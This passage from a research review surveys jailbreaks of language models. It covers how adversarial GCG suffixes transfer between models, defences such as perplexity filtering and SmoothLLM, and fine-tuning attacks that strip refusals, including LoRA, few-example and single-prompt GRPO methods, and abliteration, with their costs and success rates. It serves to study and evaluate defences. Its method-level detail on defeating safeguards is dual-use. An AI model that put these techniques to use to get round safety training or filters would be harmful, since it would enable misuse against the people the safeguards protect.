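| Suffix made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

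The ensemble row counts a request as answered if any one of four suffixes worked. PaLM-2, a Google model, also had eight replies checked for every prompt, which gave the attack up to 32 chances per request. This makes its 66.0% hard to compare with the other figures. The paper's text gives different ensemble results for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). The figure for GPT-4 would put it above Claude 1 instead of just below.

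Joining the suffixes made the attack succeed more often on GPT-3.5 but less often on GPT-4, which frequently responded to the longer input by asking what the user meant. One member of the team reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and the model then answered nearly all of them.

Before publication, the team showed preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected the examples in the paper to stop working but thought the underlying weakness would be much harder to fix.

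### Why some models were easier to reach

Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's origins explained much of the pattern. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it in effect a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image recognition had shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. On this view, Claude 2's low figure does not prove that it was more robust, because the suffixes in the table did not come from a copy of Claude. Claude's chat website also appeared to screen messages before they reached the model.

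One of their results fits this explanation only loosely. Suffixes made on a LLaMA model fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of hosted models, but that average does not show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude in particular.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea more directly. They fine-tuned a source model on the target model's replies to harmless prompts, and attacks made on the source then transferred better to the target. The source had seen none of the target's refusals, so the improvement must have come from a broader resemblance between the two models. This supports the guess about Vicuna. It is also bad news for providers, because they cannot stop users from collecting harmless replies.

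A suffix can also fit its source models too closely. In Zou and colleagues' four-model search, success on hosted models rose during the first half of the run and then declined, while the loss on the source models never went back up. An attacker who keeps the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore get one that transfers poorly.

In later tests, suffixes transferred between models much less reliably than the first results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search three times for each combination of source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate, using a trained classifier to judge success. Zou and colleagues had judged it by string matching, which Souly and colleagues later found badly overcounts successes.

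The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one of the Starling models. All three had received safety training through RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that trains directly on comparisons between replies. Suffixes made on one size of Llama 2 Chat did not work on the other. Suffixes made directly on Llama 2 13B Chat added only 4 percentage points on average, even on that model. When Meade and colleagues searched on both Llama 2 models together, two of the three resulting suffixes produced no harmful replies from either.

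They nevertheless reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They accept that transferable suffixes exist but object that most runs of GCG fail to find one, so a single successful suffix is weak evidence of what an attacker can expect from another run. These failures may also explain why their results on Llama 2 are so far from the 84% in the original paper.

The claim that one suffix works on many requests held up better. On models trained to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone, most suffixes also worked on new requests from five other collections. Several of these models refused nearly every request made without a suffix, but learning from examples of refusal had given them little resistance to attack.

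Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had earlier tried five suffixes on two models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). The suffixes often failed and did not seem to transfer robustly. Words in a suffix sometimes affected the answer too. One suffix contained a programming term for a table, and the model occasionally formatted its reply as a table. The test was small and preliminary, and the researchers were presenting fine-tuning as an alternative, but the larger study by Meade and colleagues found similar problems.

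Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the properties of a suffix that predict transfer. They made 40,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models. On three of the four models, the best predictor of success on a new request was how far the suffix pushed the model's internal activations away from its refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ. How similar the new request was in meaning to the original predicted little. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

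Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder target, transferred to Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 transferred to Llama 3.2. If this holds generally, an attacker can find suffixes that transfer more often by searching on a well-defended open model.

Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward the push away from refusal. At the best setting, this raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% of request and suffix pairs. The rise suggests that the push helps cause transfer as well as predicting it. Even so, an average suffix rarely works on that model, which is why headline results rely on choosing the best suffix or trying several.

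### Filtering out gibberish

A string of unrelated tokens looks nothing like an ordinary message, and the first defences took advantage of that. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}\big)$$

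and the filter blocks any prompt whose value exceeds a threshold. Suppose a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, followed by 10 suffix tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The ordinary part has a log perplexity of 1.6 and the suffix 9.2, but the average over the whole prompt is only 3.1. A second version of the filter therefore divides the prompt into short windows and blocks it if any one of them is too unlikely.

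Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain request in AdvBench, all of which are harmful. The filter therefore detects odd text, and stopping harmful requests in plain English still depends on the model's safety training. On five open models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes got past the basic filter, and none got past the windowed one.

The basic filter blocked about 6% of normal instructions and the windowed filter about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks instead.

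An attacker who knows about the filter can make the search favour likelier text. Zou and colleagues had predicted that detectors would fail against such attackers, as they had for images, where attackers learned to fool the detector and the model together. At first the prediction looked wrong, because when Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss, the search could not both lower perplexity and break the model's refusals. Once 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, the attack was about as effective as no attack. Jain and colleagues thought existing methods of searching over text were too weak, and left open whether better ones would overcome the filter.

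Within six months there was evidence that adversarial suffixes could evade a perplexity filter. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested models on a simplified task in which the forbidden output was the word "purple". The filter separated normal prompts from standard suffixes perfectly, but suffixes designed to evade it had lower perplexity than the normal prompts.

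*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a related limit in defending against instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. The perplexity filter it tested caught unreadable attacks extremely well but did poorly against those written in readable language.

### Breaking the suffix with random changes

Suffixes tuned token by token are also easy to damage. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly replaced 10% of a suffix's characters, which cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. An ordinary request usually remains understandable despite a few typing errors.

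SmoothLLM uses this difference as a defence. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. The changes are spread across the whole prompt because the location of any suffix is unknown. An automatic judge then labels each reply as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies that have the majority label.

If each altered copy independently has a probability α of getting a safe reply, the defence succeeds with probability

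$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If α, the chance that one copy is safe, were 0.8, for example, the majority of five copies would be safe 94% of the time and the majority of nine 98%. Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for α by assuming that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. Real suffixes fit that assumption only approximately, so the formula does not provide a guarantee for a deployed model.

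Without the defense, Vicuna answered 98% of requests under GCG and Llama 2 answered about half. With two copies, the rates fell to 14% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2, and with more than six, both fell below 1%. Running a model several times takes a provider much more computation, but the attacker needed far more still, because GCG used about 256,000 model queries to make a single suffix.

Random changes also made answers to ordinary prompts worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when 5% of the characters were altered. Robey and colleagues avoided most of this loss by using the altered copies only to vote on whether a prompt was an attack, then answering the original prompt if the vote was no.

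The defence also depends on the judge that decides whether a reply is a jailbreak. When the prompt was changed more heavily, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this harmless reply as a successful jailbreak.

SmoothLLM helped much less against attacks in ordinary language, whose meaning survives a few changed characters. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, still succeeded about half as often on Vicuna and GPT-4 as it did without SmoothLLM. The 2024 version of the paper called SmoothLLM the state of the art against four attacks, while the abstract of the 2025 journal version claims "improved robustness".

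### Attacks adapted to their targets

Much of the apparent safety of models in 2023 and early 2024 came from testing them against a fixed attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, adapted their attack to each model. According to a GPT-4 judge, they succeeded on 100% of requests for a long list of models, including all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The list also included a model whose developers had trained it specifically to resist GCG, so that training evidently protected it against little besides that kind of search.

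The result does not settle how well SmoothLLM works. Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against this attack, and the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero. But they redesigned only GCG to get around the defence, and the redesigned version did no better than the original. The history of the perplexity filter gives some reason to expect that the stronger attack would recover if it were redesigned in a similar way.

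### Suffixes against newer models

Suffixes made on open models now rarely work on the hosted models that researchers have tested. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks with 100 harmful requests and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses. They counted a request as answered if at least one attempt succeeded, out of 15 attempts for the first three rows below and 36 for the last. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

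| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG suffixes made on other models | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, made on other models | 100% | 9% | 44% |
| Most effective template that disguises the request | 100% | 98% | 60% |

With no attack (first row), GPT-3.5 answered more than half the requests when asked 15 times, so its 99% rate with the suffixes overstates their effect. Claude Sonnet 4 answered slightly fewer requests with the suffixes than without them.

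Other comparisons found similar results. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests with GPT-4.1 and on none with GPT-5. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG for a different purpose, to make AI agents follow instructions planted in the material they read. Suffixes made on a small Qwen3 model worked about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%. All these hosted models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

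These tests cannot show what caused the difference. Providers may have improved their safety training, added filters that catch strange text, or built models that are less like the open ones researchers use to make suffixes. Meade and colleagues had declined to draw firm conclusions about hosted models for this reason.

Open models offer a cleaner test because researchers can run GCG on them directly. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded on 5% of requests with Llama 3 8B, compared with 77% on a Mistral model. The paper is too generous in crediting Meta's safety training with producing robust refusals. In tests by Luo and Han, the attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues got a Llama 3 model to answer every request, even though it had not been adapted to that model. A low GCG score, like the failed searches of June 2023, is weak evidence that a model is safe. GPT-4o resisted 85% of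 the requests with GCG suffixes but answered 98% of the same requests when a readable template disguised them.

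## Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusal (October 2023)

A jailbreak prompt has to accompany every harmful request, and it may stop working when the developer updates the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an attacker trains the model once and can then ask in plain language. Many more people could do this by the autumn of 2023, because Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 Chat in July and OpenAI had started letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August. In October and November, four research teams reported that fine-tuning on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers removed most of a model's refusals and left its other abilities nearly intact.

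### One hundred examples and eight open models

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples. The training took about one GPU hour, equivalent to running one graphics processor for an hour. They then asked each model 200 harmful questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware. None of the training examples came from these categories, so a model that had learned to answer only the kinds of question it was trained on would have kept refusing.

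Phrase matching alone misjudges some replies, so Yang and colleagues used a program to classify only the clear cases and read the rest themselves. To check whether the attack damaged the models' general abilities, they averaged scores on six standard tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, before | After | Average ability score, before | After |
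|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

Some individual scores changed more than the averages. Baichuan 2 7B gained 7.9 points on a set of reasoning tasks and lost 6.3 on physical common sense. Seven of the eight models lost up to three points on school maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have suppressed some abilities and that the attack restored them, but they did not test this. On ordinary instructions, ratings by GPT-4 and a reward model showed no obvious difference between the original models and the altered ones.

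Where developers disclosed a figure, safety training had used between 70,000 and 200,000 examples. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat on other amounts of harmful data. The model answered 93.0% of the questions after training on 50 examples, and all of them after training on 500. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell as the number of examples grew.

Two annotators rated the replies that the 13B model gave after training on 100 examples. They put 76% in the most harmful of five grades and 18% in the next. Nobody checked whether the instructions in these replies would have worked, which matters because models of this size often lack the knowledge to answer a technical question well.

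The number of harm categories in the training data made little difference. When Yang and colleagues drew the 100 examples from two categories instead of ten, an automatic harmfulness score on the test questions fell from 0.0153 to 0.0138.

Fine-tuning on only English examples also removed most refusals in Chinese and French. Yang and colleagues machine-translated the 200 test questions into both languages. Llama 2 13B Chat went from answering 19.5% of the Chinese questions to 98.5%, and from 19.0% of the French ones to 92.5%. Baichuan 2 13B rose from 7.0% to 88.0% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 97.0% in French. Before fine-tuning, Llama had refused every question in English, so its safety training had carried over to the other two languages less completely than the attack did.

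Each training example was a single question and answer, but the altered models kept giving unsafe replies in longer conversations. Annotators took 30 questions that a model had already answered and continued each conversation for up to four turns. In 28 of the 30, the second reply was still unsafe, and the share of unsafe replies declined only slightly after that.

### Ten examples on a hosted model

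Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model whose weights they could not see, on smaller sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. None of these instructions appeared in the training data. The table gives each model's harmfulness rate, the share of replies graded 5 out of 5.

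| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama 2 it consisted of five gradient steps.

Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, which told the model to follow every user instruction. The first column is therefore a control for the prompt, which hardly ever produced a harmful reply by itself. A lenient judge cannot explain the rise either, because the same judge found almost no harmful replies from the unaltered models, but it could still have inflated the later figures somewhat.

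The small differences along the GPT-3.5 row mean little, given how much results can vary between identical training runs. The jump for Llama 2 between 10 and 50 examples is much larger. It is unclear why GPT-3.5 Turbo needed less data, because the two models differ in many ways, including the training procedure, which OpenAI controls for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A second team repeated the ten-example test on GPT-3.5 in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023). Fine-tuning raised the model's average harmfulness grade on AdvBench requests from 4.33 to 4.85 out of 5. Qi and colleagues, whose judging method the team followed, had started from an average of 1.13 on their own requests. The repeat adds only weak support because the model's grade had little room to rise.

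### LoRA and a model with 70 billion parameters

Yang et al. and Qi et al. both trained every weight of the open models they attacked. Yang et al. stopped at 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware for larger models. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, since the program must also store a gradient and other working values for every weight it changes.

LoRA avoids most of that expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a way to adapt large models to ordinary tasks. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a second path:

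$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If W has d rows and d columns, A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, called the rank, is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present in it. B then turns these into adjustments to all d outputs. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67.1 million entries. With a rank of 8, A and B have 8 × 8,192 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.2% of the original matrix's total. After training, the product BA can be added to W because they have the same shape, so the altered model runs no slower than the original.

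Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the changes from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A rank of one or two was enough for some tasks, even though the matrices were 12,288 numbers wide. This fitted their hypothesis that adapting a trained model to a new task takes a change of low "intrinsic rank", meaning one made up of a few patterns.

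Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove refusals from all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, was the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. They stored the frozen weights at reduced precision, about one byte per parameter, so the 70B model fit on one GPU. Preparing the data and renting the GPU cost less than $200.

They built their own test, RefusalBench, because they found AdvBench too limited. Llama 2 70B Chat refused 744 of its 783 core questions (95%). The fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%), with no more than two in any category. Fine-tuning did not reduce the model's general ability. Its accuracy went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

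RefusalBench also has 103 questions about copyright, which the fine-tuning data did not cover. With these included, the refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies that the model refused about 12 of them. Fine-tuning had mostly removed refusal on copyright too, but less completely than in the trained categories.

To check that fine-tuning did more than a prompt could, Lermen and colleagues added a simple jailbreak prompt to every AdvBench request. The original Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of them, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models, given the same prompt, refused none. All these figures count refusals, detected by phrase matching and, for RefusalBench, by a person who read every reply from the fine-tuned model. They don't measure how useful the answers were.

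Meta had described Llama 2's safety training and adversarial testing in detail, but had not discussed that someone might fine-tune the model to undo the safety training. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to test for this before releasing weights, because developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) tested LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, and found that versions fine-tuned with LoRA answered more harmful requests than fully fine-tuned versions, even though LoRA changes far fewer numbers in the model. Both were trained on the same data, which included some harmful samples. When the researchers removed those samples and trained again, the difference disappeared. They concluded that LoRA picks up a small amount of harmful data more readily than full fine-tuning does.

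### GPT-4

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, was harder to retrain than the models in the earlier tests. The work was part of safety testing in collaboration with OpenAI and used the company's fine-tuning service. It used 340 examples and cost an estimated total of under $245, including about $63 for the training itself.

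GPT-4 answered 4 of 59 test prompts (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after. The four it answered before fine-tuning were mild or ambiguous, such as a request for tax advice. One member of the team generated the replies and another graded them without knowing which model had written them. The grader counted an answer as harmful even if it included an attempt to dissuade the user from the plan.

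| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 |
| AGIEval (human entrance exams) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 |

The altered GPT-4 lost up to three points on these tests and still scored far above GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker who can fine-tune GPT-4 therefore keeps most of its advantage over the weaker model.

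The 59 test prompts were drawn at random from the same collection as the training prompts, so they show how the model behaved on familiar kinds of request. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder prompts. The fine-tuned model answered 10 of these directly and refused 6, including requests about weapons. It answered those 6 after a short conversation that encouraged it to agree with the user, while the original GPT-4 still refused after the same conversation. The refusals that remained after fine-tuning were therefore much weaker. Sixteen prompts are too few to give a reliable rate for such requests.

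These results also depended on OpenAI's screening of uploaded data. Zhan and colleagues' examples passed the screening, but *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reports that the GPT-4 filter blocked the harmful datasets.

### Why so little data is enough

An attacker can undo a model's refusals with ten or a hundred examples, while a developer needs many thousands to teach them, possibly because the attacker has less to teach. In their review of earlier research, Yang and colleagues mention a finding that 1,000 examples are enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions, on the assumption that its knowledge comes from pretraining and later training only triggers its use. If the same assumption holds for harmful subjects, an attacker's examples only have to change whether the model answers, without teaching it anything about those subjects.

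Qi and colleagues took the five gradient steps as a sign that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They also pointed out that large models generally learn well from a few examples. Customers pay for fine-tuning because a small dataset can change a model's behaviour broadly, and the same ability lets a few harmful examples remove refusal.

Neither argument by itself explains why the effect spreads to categories that the examples never mention. For that, refusals in different categories have to depend on something in common. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the probability that a chat model refuses a harmful request is

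$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(s + c)$$

where s is a shared tendency to refuse harmful requests of any kind, c is an extra tendency for the category in question, and σ again turns a number into a probability. With invented values of s = 6 and c = 1 for malware, the model refuses 99.9% of requests for malware. Now someone fine-tunes it on fraud alone, and s falls to −2. The model then refuses only 27% of requests for malware, although no example mentioned the subject. If each category had its own separate rule instead, with s = 0 and c = 7, the training on fraud would leave malware at 99.9%.

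Fine-tuning in Yang and colleagues' study removed nearly all refusals in the three categories left out of the training data, which is consistent with refusal having a large part that is shared across categories. Some refusals survived in the copyright questions and in Zhan and colleagues' harder prompts, which suggests that the category also matters a little. The test questions may also have resembled the training examples in style, which would make the loss of refusals appear to spread more widely across categories than it does.

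Zhan and colleagues suggest that the shared part is broader than harm. They propose that fine-tuning increases "affirmativeness", a general willingness to go along with the user. The conversation that overcame the last six refusals supports this, since it involved asking the model to agree with statements unrelated to harmful subjects. But six cases are too few to establish it, and they didn't examine the model's internals.

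Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened refusals, though much less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. Fine-tuning of any kind may therefore make a model forget some of its safety training, but this forgetting does not account for most of the effect of harmful examples.

The explanations offered in late 2023 were all based on the models' outputs. Researchers in 2024 examined the models' internals and found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, which made the idea of surface-level change more precise.

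### From hours to minutes

*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing a model's refusals took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard fine-tuning methods removed the refusals of Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes for less than $0.50, and those of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model, still on a single GPU.

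These costs cover only the rented computer, whereas the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent also paid for the data, so comparing the two numbers overstates the fall in total cost. But most people would never have to pay either cost. One person's training run can produce a file of less than 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the original model can add that file to get the same effect immediately.

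### A single prompt (2026)

The four teams' attacks in 2023 required harmful answers for the model to imitate. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained models on a single prompt with no example answer. The prompt was a fairly mild request for disinformation, yet the training removed most refusals from 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

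Their method is reinforcement learning of a kind that many developers use to improve reasoning, known as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a second language model scores each one. In this case it gave higher scores to replies that did what the prompt asked. GRPO then compares each score r with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r}$$

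where μ is the average score of the group and σᵣ its standard deviation. Suppose four replies get invented scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their average is 0.4, so only the last has a positive value of A (about 1.7), and training makes replies like it more probable. Then the model writes a new group, and the process repeats. A KL penalty, as in RLHF, helps to protect the model's other abilities.

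"One prompt" therefore understates how much the model learned from. It was trained on many replies, each with a score, and the scoring model's judgements took the place of the human-approved or pre-written answers used elsewhere. The attacker no longer needs a collection of harmful text.

The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on five sets of harmful requests. It also includes results for training on a larger set of prompts and for abliteration, which removes the model's refusal direction from its weights without training.

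| Requests | Before | One prompt | Larger set of prompts | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 91% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 77% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 61% | 18% |

The requests in Sorry-Bench fall into 44 categories, most of which have little to do with disinformation. After training on the one prompt, GPT-OSS-20B answered at least 60% of the requests in every category.

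The last row shows that a model can answer a request without giving a useful answer. On StrongREJECT, whose judge gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing replies, the single-prompt model had a success rate of 46%, about half its score on the other sets. This was also the only set on which the larger collection of prompts did clearly better than the single prompt. Abliteration scored 98% on AdvBench but 18% on StrongREJECT, so a comparison based on the older benchmarks would have ranked it first.

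Russinovich and colleagues scored each method by multiplying its success rate by the share of general ability that the model kept. Across the 15 models, the single-prompt method averaged 79%, the version with more prompts 81%, and abliteration 69%. Most models' average ability changed by only a few per cent, but individual skills could change more. With the single-prompt method, GPT-OSS-20B's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 0.69 to 0.59, while its MMLU score rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

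Russinovich and colleagues also investigated why training on one subject affected all the others. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to rate the harmfulness of 100 varied requests from 0 to 9, before and after training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the requests got a lower rating. They take this as a sign that training changed the model's general notion of harm, which would be one form of the shared tendency in the example above.

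The ratings only partly support that reading. Because they are the model's own answers, training it to comply may lower them without changing how it represents the requests. The average of 5.96 is also still on the harmful half of the scale, so the altered model continued to rate most of these requests as harmful. A change in its ratings is therefore unlikely to fully explain why it stopped refusing.

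In a second experiment, Russinovich and colleagues examined the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B. They identified a small group of directions along which harmful and harmless prompts differ in the original model, and another such group in the trained model. They then removed each group in turn while the model responded to 42 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. It refused 28.6% of them without the original model's directions and 61.9% without the trained model's. The two groups evidently overlap, but training had shifted the directions that matter for refusal.

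The harm spread less to other kinds of content in an image model. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on 200 prompts for sexual images. The share of harmful results for such prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. They argue that a language model already has the relevant knowledge and only has to stop refusing, while an image model may never have learned to draw some harmful subjects well. If so, the broad spread in language models depends on what they learned about those subjects in pretraining.

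The models in these experiments were small by the standards of 2026, when the largest open-weight models had hundreds of billions of parameters or more. No result here shows that a single prompt would work equally well on those. However, Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that within days of the release of nearly every popular open-weight model, people publish versions with the refusals removed, mostly by abliteration. He proposes a defence that assumes the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals.

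## Harmless training data also weakens refusal (since October 2023)

Most people fine-tune a model on examples of ordinary work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, and don't intend to remove its refusals. In the same paper as the ten-example attack, Qi and colleagues tested how such training affects refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on public datasets meant only to make models more useful. The Alpaca dataset has about 50,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 with answers from people. LLaVA-Instruct is for training models to discuss images, so for that test they first connected Llama 2 to an image encoder.

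Each run made one pass over the data. The table gives the harmfulness rate on the same 330 instructions as before, scored by the same GPT-4 judge.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after training. Refusal weakened much less than after training on harmful examples, but a customer could cause this damage without knowing. The damage varied by subject, and refusals were consistently among the weakest for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, perhaps because the original safety training covered them less well.

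The Llama 2 runs used the officially recommended settings. Raising the learning rate, which moves the weights further at each step, generally made the model more harmful. Smaller batches, which give more steps based on fewer examples each, generally had the same effect. Extra passes over the data did not reliably increase the harm, possibly because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

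A few harmful examples might have slipped into the data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a cleaned version of Alpaca, and it flagged 0.6% of examples. At that rate, 50,000 examples would include about 300 flagged ones, more than the 100 harmful examples that are enough to remove most refusals. But flagged examples are not necessarily harmful, and Qi and colleagues had removed safety-related questions from their copy of Alpaca.

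School maths is a cleaner test of whether harmless data weakens refusal. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the problems in GSM8K, and the attack success rate on 400 direct harmful requests rose from 2.75% to 11%. They chose these requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail. On AdvBench the rate stayed below 1%, so a researcher who used only that benchmark would have missed the change.

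### Why harmless data might do this

One of Qi and colleagues' two conjectures was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when trained on something new. Fraser and colleagues later tested a version of this idea by having Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuning it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on the datasets' answers to the same questions. Since the training procedure was the same in both cases, most of the damage seems to come from training on unfamiliar text.

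Fraser and colleagues describe their open models as instruction-tuned, but their paper's footnotes link to versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions in the experiment, the models had few trained refusals to lose.

The other conjecture was that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, as Bai and colleagues had found with their reward models. Training on Alpaca rewards answering and almost never rewards refusing, so it could make a model favor helpfulness over harmlessness. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why some helpful data weakens refusal far more than other helpful data. When Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with a safety prompt, fine-tuning on medical conversations raised the attack success rate from about 1% to 3.75%, while fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset raised it to 21.5%.

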